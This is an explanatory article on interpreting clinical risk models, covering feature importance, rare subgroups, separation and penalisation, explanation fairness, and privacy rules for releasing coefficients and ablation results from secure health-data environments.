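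Every resample comes from the same records and has much the same correlations, so resampling can't show how coefficients would change if the correlations did. Only data from another period or hospital can show that. In the study of depression and lung disease, quality of life was nearly uncorrelated with the other features in the first group of patients, so resampling that group would have given little warning of the change of sign in the second.

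### What importance should mean

Researchers disagree about what makes a feature important, so better calculation cannot settle whether a suppressor qualifies. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) argues that a feature should count as important only if it has a statistical association with the outcome. It describes a disease marker whose normal level differs between the sexes. A model may need the patient's sex to interpret the marker, even if the disease is equally common in both sexes. A clinician who sees sex listed as important could then wrongly conclude that it affects the risk.

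Haufe and colleagues add that people use explanations to check a model against medical knowledge, look for new risk factors and choose what to treat. Scores that assign importance to suppressors can mislead them in all three. Such scores can also mislead people checking for discrimination, because a high score for sex or race may mean that the model uses that attribute to remove related differences from another measurement.

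Zhu and Apley hold that importance should describe how a feature changes the predictions of the model in use. On this view, the suppressor, age, belongs on the list. If a software fault set every patient's age to zero, the blood pressure model would give wrong risks, and staff would have no reason to check age if it were missing from the list. Zhu and Apley also require a score of zero for any feature absent from the formula, which the pattern method does not guarantee.

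Each definition has difficult cases. Gjølbye and colleagues describe an outcome that depends on whether two hidden signals have the same sign. The features that carry those signals are essential to the prediction, but neither is associated with the outcome on its own, so both would count as unimportant under a strict test of association. Such perfect balance must be rare in patient records, but partial balance could still hide a feature whose effect depends on another.

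It can also be unclear whether a model uses a feature. In the suppressor example, changing x₂ alone changes the prediction, so the model appears to use it. Among real patients, however, the prediction x₁ − x₂ equals the signal and has no relationship with x₂. Because of such cases, Haufe and colleagues question what it means for a model to base its decision on a feature.

Bladen and colleagues distinguish a feature's importance to a given model from its importance to the prediction task, and leave the analyst to choose between them. Du and colleagues consider conditional importance suitable for selecting features or deciding what to measure, where repeated information is unnecessary. To explain predictions, they prefer a method that shares credit among correlated features. It converts the features into uncorrelated ones, scores those, and passes the scores back to the original features. The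 linear version gives urea and creatinine 1.9 each, the same as their Shapley values. It gives the suppressor 0.25, so it does not satisfy those who insist that a feature must be associated with the outcome to receive credit.

The definition based on use by the model is closer to what a nurse means by asking why the alarm went off. A doctor judging whether the reasons make medical sense needs something closer to the definition based on association. An analyst who knows that a feature is a suppressor can serve both by adding a short note, such as "age: used to adjust the blood pressure reading, not a risk factor by itself".

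## When a feature matters to only a few patients

Most importance scores are averages over patients, so they depend on how many patients have a feature as well as how much it affects their predictions. A condition that dominates the predictions for one patient in 100 can still come near the bottom of a global ranking.

### How averages hide a rare condition

Suppose the ward's developers add two yes-or-no features to the logistic regression. One is a past organ transplant, which has a coefficient of 2.0 and applies to 1 per cent of patients. The other is a history of smoking, which has a coefficient of 0.6 and applies to half of patients. If a patient's predicted risk would otherwise be 6 per cent, a past transplant raises it to 32 per cent and a history of smoking raises it to 10 per cent.

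In this table the reference patient has neither feature, and masking changes every "yes" to "no".

| Measure | Transplant | Smoking |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Rise in risk for a patient who has the feature | 26 points | 4 points |
| Standardised coefficient | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Average contribution over all patients | 0.02 | 0.30 |
| Fall in the average predicted risk after masking | 0.26 points | 2.2 points |
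| Rise in the average log loss after masking | 0.003 | 0.007 |

The transplant ranks first when the measure covers only patients who have the feature, and second in every average over the ward. How far its score falls depends on the measure. A standardised coefficient multiplies the coefficient by the square root of p × (1 − p), where p is the share of patients with the feature. For the transplant, p is 0.01 and the square root is about 0.10. The average contribution multiplies the coefficient by p itself, which reduces the scores of rare features much more. A list of the ten highest averages could easily omit the transplant, even though it determines the prediction for patients who have had one.

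The AUROC hides it too. About 30 of the 3,000 test patients have had a transplant. If 10 of them deteriorate, they appear in only 6 per cent of the pairs that the AUROC counts. Suppose masking the transplant lowers the share of those pairs that the model ranks correctly from 90 to 70 per cent. The AUROC then falls by about 0.01, which could be mistaken for chance variation.

SHAP estimates a Shapley value for each feature and each patient, and many published charts rank features by the average size of these values, ignoring the sign. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) shows how this ranking can hide rare, large effects. In its model of mortality, built from 14,407 people in a United States health survey, many medical tests had a low average but a very large effect for a few people, almost always towards a higher risk. The paper recommends plotting one dot per person for each feature, so that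 readers can see a rare, large effect as a long tail of dots.

A feature ranking in *Explainable Machine Learning for Head and Neck Cancer Risk Stratification* needs the same caution. Age had an average SHAP value of about 0.75, while the diagnosis codes for difficulty swallowing and localised swelling had 0.11 each. Those averages include all the patients without the codes, so they do not show that a swelling matters less than age in the prediction for a patient who has one.

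### Twelve patients and four events

The opposite mistake is to trust a large coefficient based on only a few patients. Suppose 12 of the 7,000 training patients have a rarer condition, and 4 of those 12 deteriorated. Their odds of deteriorating are 4/8, or 0.5. The odds for everyone else are 416/6,572, or 0.063. The odds ratio is therefore 7.9 and the coefficient is 2.07, almost the same as for a transplant.

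With a single yes-or-no feature, the standard error of the coefficient is

square root of (1/4 + 1/8 + 1/416 + 1/6,572) = 0.61

The two smallest counts account for nearly all of the uncertainty, so adding thousands of patients without the condition would hardly reduce it. The 95 per cent interval for the coefficient runs from 0.86 to 3.27, or an odds ratio of about 2 to 26. A patient whose risk would otherwise be 6 per cent could have a risk anywhere from 13 to 63 per cent. For the transplant, with 70 training patients and about 22 deteriorations, the odds ratio lies between about 4 and 12. A list of contributions would show the two conditions as nearly equal, although the evidence for the first is far weaker.

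Estimating risk precisely for rare kinds of patients takes a very large sample. Part 1 of *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size* works through a model of foot ulcers in people with diabetes that has three yes-or-no features. Standard sample-size criteria give a sample size of 453 participants. With that number, the 95 per cent intervals around individual risks would be 8 percentage points wide on average, but the widest would be 42 points. Narrowing every interval to 10 points or less would take 9,126 participants, 20 times as many.

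The paper does not require the larger number. If doctors offer preventive treatment above a risk of 6 per cent, a wide interval entirely above 6 per cent leads to the same decision as a narrow one. That argument helps with the decision more than the explanation, because a nurse who asks how much the condition matters still gets a vague answer.

The loss of precision is smaller when the minority is larger. Part 2 of *A decomposition of Fisher’s information to inform sample size* considers a breast cancer model developed from 920 women, 26 per cent of whom had not reached menopause. The expected average error in predicted risk is 3.2 percentage points for those women and 2.7 for the others.

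### Groups with no events, or only events

If none of the 12 patients had deteriorated, their odds of deteriorating would be zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Each further reduction in the coefficient would fit the training data slightly better, so the coefficient would have no best value. If all 12 had deteriorated, each further increase would improve the fit in the same way. This problem, called separation, occurs when a feature or combination of features perfectly predicts the outcome for some or all of the training patients.

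Software often produces a coefficient anyway. According to *No rationale for 1 variable per 10 events criterion*, this coefficient is typically extreme, has a large standard error and depends on settings such as the rule for when the program stops searching. The program may report that it finished normally, so the analyst should count the events in each category before reading any coefficients.

Zero events in 12 patients is weak evidence. If the condition had no effect and each patient had a 6 per cent risk, nearly half of groups of 12 would have no events.

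A common remedy is Firth's correction, a penalty that always gives a finite coefficient. *Bring More Data!—A Good Advice?* (Šinkovec, Geroldinger and Heinze, 2019) explains that, with one yes-or-no feature, the correction amounts to adding 0.5 to each of the four counts. For the 12 patients without an event, the odds become 0.5/12.5 and the odds ratio is 0.62, a modest reduction that matches the weak evidence. But if only three patients had a condition and all three deteriorated, the corrected odds ratio would be 110, which is finite but too large for three patients to support.

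Šinkovec and colleagues compared the correction with the usual advice to collect more data until the separation disappears. In their simulations, collecting enough data took up to 11.8 times the original sample on average, and the correction almost always did better. But with 80 patients, 10 per cent of whom had the outcome, a test based on the correction was about as unlikely to detect a true odds ratio of 16 as to give a false positive when there was no effect.

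Separation can also make the coefficients of common categories unreliable if the reference category is rare. Demir (2026), in *Aggregation-Sensitive Mortality Associations and Firth Penalized Logistic Regression After Hip Fracture Surgery*, studied 294 patients, 36 of whom died within 30 days. The reference category was the patients whom anaesthetists had graded as healthiest before surgery, almost none of whom died in that period. Ordinary logistic regression failed. With Firth's correction, patients in the sickest grade had an odds ratio of 13, with an interval from 1.5 to 1,707. An interval that wide supports little more than the conclusion that their odds of death were higher than those of the healthiest patients, although Demir calls the estimate clinically interpretable because it is finite.

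### What penalties do to rare effects

Ridge and lasso penalties also keep coefficients finite, and they can shrink a rare effect much more than a common one. Suppose a ridge penalty adds half the square of each coefficient to the total log loss over the 7,000 patients, with yes-or-no features coded as 1 and 0. The coefficient for smoking falls only from 0.60 to 0.59, because 3,500 smokers are enough to outweigh the penalty. The coefficient for the condition with 12 patients falls from 2.07 to 1.45, and their predicted risk falls from 33 to 21 per cent.

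Standardising the features first makes ridge shrink the coefficients of rare ones less, but the lasso can still remove rare features. A lasso penalty that takes about 0.1 off every standardised coefficient reduces the one for smoking from 0.30 to 0.20 and the one for the transplant from 0.20 to 0.10. In the original units the transplant's coefficient is then 1.0, which gives a predicted risk of 15 per cent instead of 32. The condition with 12 patients has a standardised coefficient of 0.09, so the lasso removes it from the model.

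This is often a reasonable trade-off for better predictions. *How to develop a more accurate risk prediction model* explains that shrinkage moves poorly calibrated risks towards the average, which can make them more accurate for new patients. Many large coefficients estimated from small groups arise by chance. When the effect is real, however, patients with the condition get a predicted risk that is too low, and the explanation understates how much the condition contributes to their risk.

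Developers also have to estimate the strength of the penalty from the same limited data. *Penalization and shrinkage methods produced unreliable clinical prediction models* found the resulting models least reliable when samples were small, which is when developers most want a penalty.

### Measuring importance inside the group

The analyst can ablate features within the subgroup and report the result separately, to show effects that are missed in the overall average. For the 30 test patients with a transplant, masking the transplant feature raises the average log loss by 0.34, roughly 100 times the rise over the whole ward.

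Masking lowers all 30 patients' log-odds by the same amount, so the AUROC within the group stays the same. Shuffling the feature among the 30 changes none of their predictions, because they all have the same value.

Subgroup ablation can also show which other features matter in the group. For example, temperature may be less useful to a neural network for transplant patients, because drugs that suppress the immune system can mute a fever. *Interpretability and Explainability for Clinical AI*, an online textbook chapter, recommends calculating shuffling scores separately for each demographic group. It points out that a high overall rank for blood pressure does not show whether a sepsis model responds to blood pressure the same way in every racial group.

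An estimate from so few patients is imprecise. With 10 deteriorations among 30 patients, the 95 per cent interval around the 0.34 runs from about 0 to 0.7. Refitting the network on transplant patients alone would be worse, because the training data include only 70 of them and the network would mostly learn chance patterns.

A local explanation doesn't average across patients. It lists a transplant contribution of 2.0 for the transplant patient and none for anyone else, and the hospital doesn't need to know in advance which subgroups to examine. But it doesn't show how much evidence supports each coefficient. The condition whose coefficient was learned from 12 patients appears just above the transplant, with a contribution of 2.07. The display could add "based on few past patients", with the exact count where privacy rules allow it.

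### Borrowing strength from other patients

A separate model for each subgroup lets features work differently in each, but wastes what the groups have in common. Pooling is a compromise. Suppose the coefficient for lactate is 0.5 over the whole ward and 1.3 among transplant patients, where its standard error is 0.4. If coefficients typically differ between patient groups by about 0.2, the best weight for the subgroup's own estimate is

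0.2² / (0.2² + 0.4²) = 0.2

and the pooled coefficient is 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.66. As more transplant patients arrive, the standard error falls and the estimate moves towards whatever their own records show. The cost is an assumption that the groups resemble one another. If lactate really does behave differently after a transplant, pooling will conceal most of the difference until the evidence is strong.

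In *Group Probability-Weighted Tree Sums for Interpretable Modeling of Heterogeneous Data*, Nasseri, Singh and colleagues (2022) tried another form of pooling on data from injured children, split into those under and over two years old. They first estimated how closely each child resembled each age group, using every feature except age. They then trained a short set of rules for each group on data from all the children, giving more weight to those who resembled that group.

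The explanations differed between age groups in a way that makes medical sense. For neck injuries, the rules for older children included neck pain and head pain, which a child has to report. The rules for children under two used only signs that staff can assess without asking, such as a substantial injury to the torso. A single ranking for all children could put neck pain near the top, which wouldn't help staff examining a baby.

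The table shows the specificity of each approach when the rules had to detect at least 92 per cent of injuries.

| Injury | One model for all ages | Separate models | Pooled models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain | 23.8% | 39.9% | 42.0% |
| Neck | 39.1% | 38.7% | 42.2% |
| Abdomen | 32.1% | 18.8% | 29.7% |

For brain injuries, most of the gain came from having separate models, and pooling added a little. For abdominal injuries, separate models did badly, probably because dividing only 203 injuries between two age groups left too few in each. Pooling recovered most of that loss but did not beat the single model, except when the models had to detect 94 per cent of injuries. A hospital should therefore compare the approaches at the sensitivity it intends to use.

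### How many events, and how many subgroups

An analyst can set a minimum number of events below which the report makes no statement about a group. The minimum should depend on the precision readers need. Readers can know an odds ratio to within a factor of two either way only if 1/events + 1/non-events in the group is no more than about 0.125, which a group with 12 events and 24 non-events just meets. The familiar rule of ten events per feature can't replace this minimum, because the total number of events can be large while one category has none. *No rationale for 1 variable per 10 events criterion* also rejects the rule in its title.

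A minimum group size leaves the smallest groups without an explanation. Readers may take a blank entry to mean that nothing unusual happens in those groups, so "too few patients to judge" is a better entry.

Testing many subgroups can produce false findings even when each subgroup is large enough. If an analyst tests 20 independent groups with no real effect at the usual 5 per cent threshold, the chance of at least one false finding is 64 per cent. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.25 per cent here. For the condition with 12 patients and 4 events, this widens the interval for the odds ratio from 2–26 to 1.2–51. The correction reduces false findings but misses more real effects, especially in small groups. A less strict alternative limits the expected share of reported findings that are false, which suits a first search whose results will be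 checked against later data.

It also helps to test whether groups differ from one another, instead of testing each one separately. In Demir's study, the odds ratio for death within a year for men compared with women was 2.71 among patients in their eighties and 0.97 among those aged 90 or over. Only the first was clearly different from 1, but the test for any difference between the age groups gave a p-value of 0.35. Chance could easily explain the contrast, so these results don't show that sex matters at 85 and not at 95.

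Analysts who test only obvious groups may miss the worst problems. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) used an algorithm to search for groups in which medical-imaging models performed unusually. The 15 groups it found had larger disparities than 17 groups defined by recorded facts about the patients and images. In one group it found, a model that detects enlarged hearts correctly cleared fewer than 2 per cent of the patients without the condition. The same kind of search could look for groups with unusual explanations instead of unusual performance. Because the search picks out extreme groups, the analyst should confirm them in patients the search did not use.

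### When explanations are less accurate for some groups

LIME explains a prediction using a simpler model that imitates the original, and the imitation may be closer for some groups than for others. In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) compared groups on fidelity, which is how closely the explanation reproduces the original model's predictions.

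One of their four datasets covered 21,139 intensive-care patients, and the models predicted death. The fidelity of LIME's explanations, measured by AUROC, differed between men and women by 3.0 percentage points for a logistic regression and 1.7 for a neural network. Both figures varied by almost as much between repeats, so they are weak evidence of a gap. A small decision tree built to imitate the logistic regression had a more convincing gap of 8.1 points. Their largest gap, a 21-point shortfall in accuracy for the worst-served group, came from law-school data and is weak evidence about hospitals.

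SHAP had no gap when it used every feature, because its values then add up exactly to the prediction. Its gaps appeared when the researchers limited the number of features, which also widened LIME's. Hospital displays usually have room for only a few features. If a display always shows the same ten, chosen by their average contribution across the ward, it will explain most smokers' risks fairly well but omit the main reason for a transplant patient's risk. Choosing the largest contributions for each patient reduces the problem, though the list then changes from patient to patient.

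Researchers disagree about why explanations can be less reliable for minority patients. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a review, describes a study of healthcare predictions in which SHAP and LIME were less faithful and less stable for these patients. The study attributed this to the small number of such patients in the training data. In *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation* (2024), Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues found that group size mattered little in simulated data. Changing a group's share of the training records produced gaps between groups of at most 1.6 percentage points, but the gap for a neural network reached 27.6 points when a feature had a different relationship with the outcome in each group.

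The two results may be compatible. Even the smallest group in the simulation had about 700 training records, so the experiment did not test a group anywhere near as small as 12 patients. Balagopalan and colleagues also found that the group with the worst explanations was not always the smallest, and that balancing the groups did not reliably close the gaps. In the intensive-care data, balancing made the gap for the logistic regression much larger.

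Stability is a separate property from fidelity. *GESD* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) measures it by making small random changes to a person's inputs, recalculating the explanation and recording how much it changes. It then compares the average change between groups. The tests used data on credit, reoffending and school students, so hospitals would have to work out what difference matters clinically. Each calculation also sampled only 100 people, which would include about one transplant patient.

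Making a model fairer can also change its explanations more for one group of patients than for another. Anderson and Visweswaran (2025), in *The Effect of Enforcing Fairness on Reshaping Explanations in Machine Learning Models*, retrained models of urinary infection in young children so that their error rates would be similar for Black and non-Black patients. They ranked the seven features by SHAP before and after retraining. For logistic regression, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.89 for Black patients and 0.96 for the others. For a neural network, it was 0.57 and 0.75. With only seven features, a few changes in rank can shift these correlations a lot. Retraining also cut the share of infections the neural network detected from 53 per cent to about 1 per cent, so its new ranking explains a model that should not be used.

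### Missing tests and fewer visits

Records can be less complete for some groups of patients. A model may then give weight to a sign of incomplete records, and staff may mistake that weight for a clinical effect.

Suppose heart failure is equally common among patients who see a doctor regularly and those who rarely do, at 20 per cent. Patients with heart failure have a 20 per cent risk of deterioration, and everyone else has a 5 per cent risk. Doctors have recorded 90 per cent of the heart failure among regular visitors, but only half of it among people with few visits. Among patients with no recorded heart failure, 2 per cent of regular visitors and 11 per cent of those with few visits actually have it, so their risks of deterioration are 5.4 and 6.7 per cent. A model trained on these patients would give "few visits" a coefficient of about 0.2, although visits have no effect on health in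 this example. If people with few visits mostly live in one district or speak one language, the model may give the weight to the district or language instead, and it may look like a fact about the people.

A missing test can mislead in the other direction. Doctors weren't worried about most of the patients who have no lactate result, so "lactate not ordered" might have a coefficient of −1.0 and lower a predicted risk from 15 per cent to 6 per cent. The lower figure is falsely reassuring for a patient who had no test because nobody understood the symptoms they were describing.

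*Interpretability and Explainability for Clinical AI* gives a similar hypothetical case, in which a sepsis model learns to require more severe symptoms before it raises an alert for Black patients, because the records reflect delays in their care. The head and neck cancer study had a related problem in real data. Some of its most influential diagnosis codes, including one for cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes, were better interpreted as early signs of the disease or traces of the diagnostic work-up than as causes. If no doctor has examined a patient's swelling, the record has no code for it, and the model cannot add any risk for it.

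An analyst can look for this by comparing how often each group has tests, visits and recorded diagnoses. The analyst can also refit the model on patients with reasonably complete records. If the coefficient for the district shrinks towards zero, it was probably reflecting the missing records. The drawback is that this check leaves out the patients with the least complete records.

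## What privacy rules allow to be reported

An analyst who finds a large effect among 12 patients may not be allowed to publish it, because the figures could reveal what happened to some of them. The restriction depends on who will read the explanation.

Staff treating a patient may see that patient's record. A bedside list of contributions that gives the respiratory rate as 26 only repeats the chart, so it raises no new privacy question. A committee paper, a journal article or a model sent to another hospital reaches people who have no right to see the records behind it. Researchers often have to prepare such material in a secure data environment (also called a "trusted research environment" or "safe haven"), a controlled system where they analyse health records and from which only checked results may leave.

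If a bedside display shows that a coefficient is based on 12 past patients, 4 of whom deteriorated, every nurse who uses the model learns something about patients they never treated.

### How output checking works

An output is anything a researcher wants to take out of the environment, and output checking is the review it must pass. *Disclosure Control, Output Checking and Release Policy* (Ball, 2025) describes the steps for the NHS environment in North East England and North Cumbria. The researcher fills in a form that explains the data, the selection of patients, the method and the results, and puts the file in an export folder. A reviewer looks for small counts and compares the file with earlier releases, since two tables that are harmless separately can be revealing together. The reviewer then approves the file, rejects it or sends it back for changes, and records the reasons. A standard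 request takes up to five working days. Even a single number that a researcher could memorise must go through the same process.

This environment requires a second, independent reviewer only for especially sensitive records, such as those on sexual health. OpenSAFELY, a service that researchers use to analyse NHS records in England, requires two trained checkers to review every release under its *Permitted Outputs Policy*, last updated in October 2025.

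Ablation can give the checkers a lot of work. Three ablation methods applied to four feature groups in ten subgroups produce 120 results, and the checkers need to know how many patients each result is based on.

*Quantitative Data*, an online guide to output checking, distinguishes two ways of deciding which results may be released. A rules-based system applies a fixed rule, for example that every count must include at least five people. In a principles-based system, that minimum is a rule of thumb, and researchers may ask to release a smaller count if they can show that it identifies nobody and is important. Such requests must be exceptional, and the checker makes the final decision.

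According to the guide, all major UK research environments for social science and public health are principles-based, except in Northern Ireland. Some are stricter in practice than this suggests. UK LLC's *Statistical Disclosure Control (SDC)*, updated in January 2026, says reviewers will reject any file with a count under 10, including zero. UK LLC combines data from many owners with different thresholds and chose one rule that satisfies them all.

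### Small counts and rounding

Small-number suppression means withholding counts below a set threshold so that readers cannot identify individuals. OpenSAFELY's *Applying statistical disclosure control* shows the danger with a table in which the 21–30 age band contains one person, who has heart disease. Anyone who knows who that person is can learn the diagnosis from the table.

OpenSAFELY's current threshold for withholding small counts is 7, announced in September 2023, though its pages also mention 5. Researchers used to withhold counts of 5 or fewer and round the rest to the nearest 5. OpenSAFELY's *Updated disclosure control guidance* explains that this turned 6 and 7 into 5, and 8 into 10, so a published 5 could only mean 6 or 7. Researchers now withhold counts of 7 or fewer before rounding, so the smallest published number is 10, which covers counts from 8 to 12.

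In the United States, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) sets the rule for research on Medicare and Medicaid patients. Its *Limited Data Set (LDS) Data Use Agreement (DUA)*, whose current terms took effect on 11 August 2026, prohibits publishing any patient count from 1 to 10, or any percentage or formula that would reveal such a count. The *CMS Cell Size Suppression Policy* (2024), by CMS's support contractor ResDAC, confirms that zero is allowed. The rule also covers patients whom researchers excluded from a study, so a flow chart showing 7 exclusions at the last step would break it.

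The table applies these thresholds to two groups from the ward, the 12 training patients with a rare condition and the 30 test patients with a transplant.

| Data environment | Counts withheld | 12 patients, 4 deteriorated | 30 patients, 10 deteriorated |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSAFELY | 7 or fewer; the rest rounded to the nearest 5 | 10, withheld | 30, 10 |
| North East and North Cumbria | Under 10 | 12, withheld | 30, 10 |
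| UK LLC | Under 10, including zero | 12, withheld | 30, 10 |
| CMS | 1 to 10 | 12, withheld | 30, withheld |

No environment would release the count of 4. Reporting it as "33 per cent of 12" would not help, because anyone could work out the count. The North East and North Cumbria policy applies its threshold to the number of patients behind any derived statistic, so an average contribution calculated from 9 patients could not be released either.

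Rounding counts to the nearest 5 makes rates in small groups imprecise. If OpenSAFELY publishes rounded counts of 30 transplant patients and 10 deteriorations, the true counts could be 28 to 32 and 8 to 12, so the share who deteriorated could be between 25 and 43 per cent. For the whole ward, with 600 deteriorations, rounding barely changes the rate.

Privacy rules can also affect the choice of reference patient. In its own secure environment, CMS bars medians, minimums, maximums and percentiles from samples of fewer than 50. An analyst there could not base a reference patient on the medians of 30 transplant patients, but could use the medians of a whole ward of 50 or more.

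### Why coefficients count as safe

Output checkers usually treat a table of coefficients as safe, but a table of counts as unsafe until they have examined it. *Quantitative Data* describes model coefficients as having no meaningful risk. The argument for this comes from Ritchie's *Disclosure control for regression outputs* (2011), which first circulated at the UK's Office for National Statistics in 2006.

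A count describes a few people directly, while a coefficient combines the values of every patient in the training data. Ritchie's argument is about ordinary linear regression, in which each coefficient gives an outsider one equation. A model with 20 features and a constant, trained on 7,000 patients, gives 21 equations about 147,000 feature values and outcomes. The outsider would already have to know nearly all the other values to work out any one of them exactly.

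The exception is a model whose inputs are all yes-or-no features, because its coefficients are little more than a table of averages. Suppose a logistic regression has one such feature, with a coefficient of 0.69, and six patients have the feature. Patients without it have a risk of 20 per cent, which is odds of 0.25 and log-odds of −1.39. The six patients therefore have log-odds of −0.70, odds of 0.5 and a predicted risk of 33 per cent. Since the model has no other feature to distinguish them, training sets their predicted risk equal to the share who had the outcome, which means that exactly 2 of the 6 had it.

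Rounding the coefficient even to one decimal place would not hide how many patients had the outcome, because one patient would have given −0.22 and three would have given 1.39.

Hiding the size of the group may not help either, because medical papers usually print a confidence interval, and a reader can calculate the standard error from it. If two patients with the feature had the outcome, four did not, and a large number of patients lacked the feature, the standard error is the square root of 1/2 + 1/4, or 0.87. Odds of 0.5 mean that two patients stayed well for each one who did not, which would also fit counts of 1 and 2 or 3 and 6. Those counts would give standard errors of 1.22 and 0.71, so the reader can work out that the actual counts are 2 and 4.

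A ridge penalty obscures the number of deteriorations, but an outsider who knew the penalty could still recover it. For the condition with 12 patients, ridge lowered the predicted risk from 33 to 21 per cent, which would suggest about 2.5 deteriorations instead of 4. With that penalty, the difference between the two counts equals the shrunken coefficient, 1.45, so the outsider could add the coefficient to the lower count and get 4 again.

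The ward's model is safer to report because it includes age, blood pressure and other measurements. In a logistic regression without a penalty, the predicted risks of all the patients with a given yes-or-no feature add up to the number of them who had the outcome. An outsider would need each of those patients' age, blood pressure and other values to calculate that number from the model.

Ritchie also singles out models with a yes-or-no outcome, which include every deterioration model. Publishing two versions of such a model is risky if their training data differ by one patient. An outsider who knows whether that patient was above or below average on a feature can use the direction in which its coefficient moved to infer whether the patient had the outcome. If the versions differ by three or more patients, the outsider can no longer work out individual outcomes. A hospital that retrains its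 model should therefore wait for many new patients before publishing the new coefficients.

As a simple safeguard, Ritchie proposes leaving one coefficient out of the published table, if its feature is correlated with at least one other. The Office for National Statistics had used this rule since 2004 with little resistance from researchers, who often omit the constant anyway. For clinical models, the constant is a poor choice because readers need it to turn odds ratios into risks. Omitting an adjustment for the year of admission would be better. Nobody can run a model with a missing coefficient, so the safeguard suits a report about a model but not the release of the model itself.

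### Differencing in an ablation table

Differencing means subtracting one published result from another to recover a withheld one. ResDAC gives a table of 2,690 patients by age band, with only the count for people aged 85 or over hidden. The other bands are 1,900, 400, 290 and 94, so the hidden count is 6. Hiding a second band solves the problem. Duke's *Cell Size Suppression Requirements* adds that a large count can reveal a small one. For example, reporting that 36 of 40 patients stayed well reveals that 4 did not.

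The subtraction also works between separate tables. In an example from OpenSAFELY, one table shows 20 people aged 21 to 30, of whom 8 have heart disease, and another shows 19 men of that age, of whom 7 have it. The age band therefore contains one woman, who has heart disease.

Accuracy figures can reveal small groups in the same way. Suppose an analyst leaves out the results for a subgroup of six patients but publishes this ablation table, which shows the percentage of patients the model classified correctly.

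| | All 1,000 patients | The 994 outside the subgroup |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 90.0% | 90.2% |
| Laboratory tests masked | 88.0% | 88.4% |

The full model was correct for 900 of the 1,000 patients. Outside the subgroup it was correct for 897, the only whole number that gives 90.2 per cent of 994, so it classified 3 of the 6 patients in the subgroup correctly. With the laboratory tests masked, it was correct for 880 patients overall and 879 outside the subgroup, so it classified 1 of the 6 correctly. If readers also learn that the full model raised no alarms in the subgroup, they can deduce that three of these patients deteriorated, because its three errors there must have been missed deteriorations.

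Rounding to whole percentages would have prevented this. Both figures for the full model would then be 90 per cent, which is compatible with any number from 0 to 6. But rounding also hides ablation effects smaller than about a percentage point. The analyst could instead publish only the column for all patients.

An AUROC from a tiny group can reveal just as much. It is calculated by pairing each patient who deteriorated with each who did not. Six patients form 5 pairs if one or five of them deteriorated, 8 if two or four did, and 9 if three did. An AUROC of exactly 0.80 is possible only with 5 pairs, so a reader can tell that either one or five patients deteriorated.

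OpenSAFELY began rounding every count because its checkers could not anticipate all the tables that other projects might publish about overlapping groups of patients. An analyst can make the checkers' work easier by using the same patients and subgroups throughout, since each new version of a group gives someone another chance to work out a small count by subtracting one published count from another.

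### When the rules decide the method

Privacy rules can determine the choice between coefficients and ablation before anyone compares the explanations. OpenSAFELY's *Permitted Methods Policy*, last updated on 17 October 2025, permits logistic regression but bars neural networks, random forests and gradient boosting, even for researchers who don't plan to release the results. The policy's stated considerations are the cost of computing, the difficulty of checking the outputs, privacy, and the support of patients, GPs and others.

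A researcher can apply for an exception but must have written approval before starting. The policy gives the example of a network used for an intermediate step, such as making groups of patients comparable, where its outputs and performance statistics do not need to be exported. This kind of exception would not cover the fall in AUROC after ablation, which is a performance statistic. Researchers can still ablate a logistic regression, because refitting it without the laboratory tests only produces another logistic regression.

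The North East and North Cumbria policy of February 2025 bars researchers from exporting trained AI models from the research environment, although the review form mentions regression coefficients as a type of output. But anyone with a full table of coefficients and the constant can rebuild a logistic regression model. A neural network's weights cannot be exported this way, so a hospital could read about a network trained in this environment but could not install it.

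*A hierarchical approach for assessing the vulnerability of tree-based classification models* (2025) points out that researchers cannot reproduce results from models that never leave a Trusted Research Environment, and describes a shortage of tools and expertise for checking such models. One response is SACRO-ML, software presented in *Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments* (2022), which simulates attacks on a trained model to estimate what it could disclose. Reviewers can then judge each model on this evidence instead of applying a general ban.

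These restrictions apply to work done inside the environments they were written for. A hospital that trains a network on its own records must follow its own rules, but it may meet the same obstacles when it wants data from elsewhere.

### Finding out who was in the training data

Membership inference is an attempt to find out whether a particular person's record was in a model's training data. It is possible because a model usually fits its training records a little better than new ones. The fact that someone was in the data can itself be sensitive, for instance if every patient in it attended an HIV clinic.

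*Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) explains that small hospital datasets raise the privacy risk, because a model trained on few patients tends to memorise more about them. An attacker usually needs to know a good deal about a person already, and the danger would be much greater if a few facts were enough. According to *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025), a successful attack confirms that the person was in the data and may reveal where they received care. Nemecek and Yun (2025), in *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models*, found limited but measurable leakage from a language model that answers questions about patient records.

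Logistic regression models can also reveal which data they were trained on. In *Private and interpretable clinical prediction with quantum-inspired tensor train models*, Pareja Monturiol, Sinnot and colleagues (2026) studied LORIS, a logistic regression on a US government website that predicts whether cancer patients will respond to immunotherapy. Using only the website's predictions, they estimated the model's coefficients and correctly identified which of six candidate study groups the developers had trained it on.

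They then tried to distinguish models trained on 964 patients from models trained on the same patients plus a cohort of 35. They were right 71 per cent of the time using the coefficients of a regression trained once, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They were always right using coefficients averaged over many training runs, as in LORIS, because averaging removes the random differences between runs and makes the effect of the extra patients easier to see. They did hardly better than guessing with a small neural network, although they were usually right about networks too in a broader test with larger cohorts.

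This result is compatible with Ritchie, who asked whether an outsider could work out a patient's values from the coefficients. Pareja Monturiol and colleagues already had the data for every candidate cohort and asked only which ones the developers had used, so they identified groups, not individuals. Still, their result is a reason not to approve every table of coefficients automatically, particularly when one of the groups behind it is small and its members share a rare disease. It also weakens the case for permitting regression but barring networks, at least if privacy is the main reason.

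Explanations can leak information as well. In *SoK*, Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026) reviewed 25 studies of attacks that use explanations and found that no type of explanation was always unsafe and no defence always worked. Some attacks did little better than chance. Unusual records tended to leak more than typical ones, so an average over all patients can understate the risk to someone with a rare condition.

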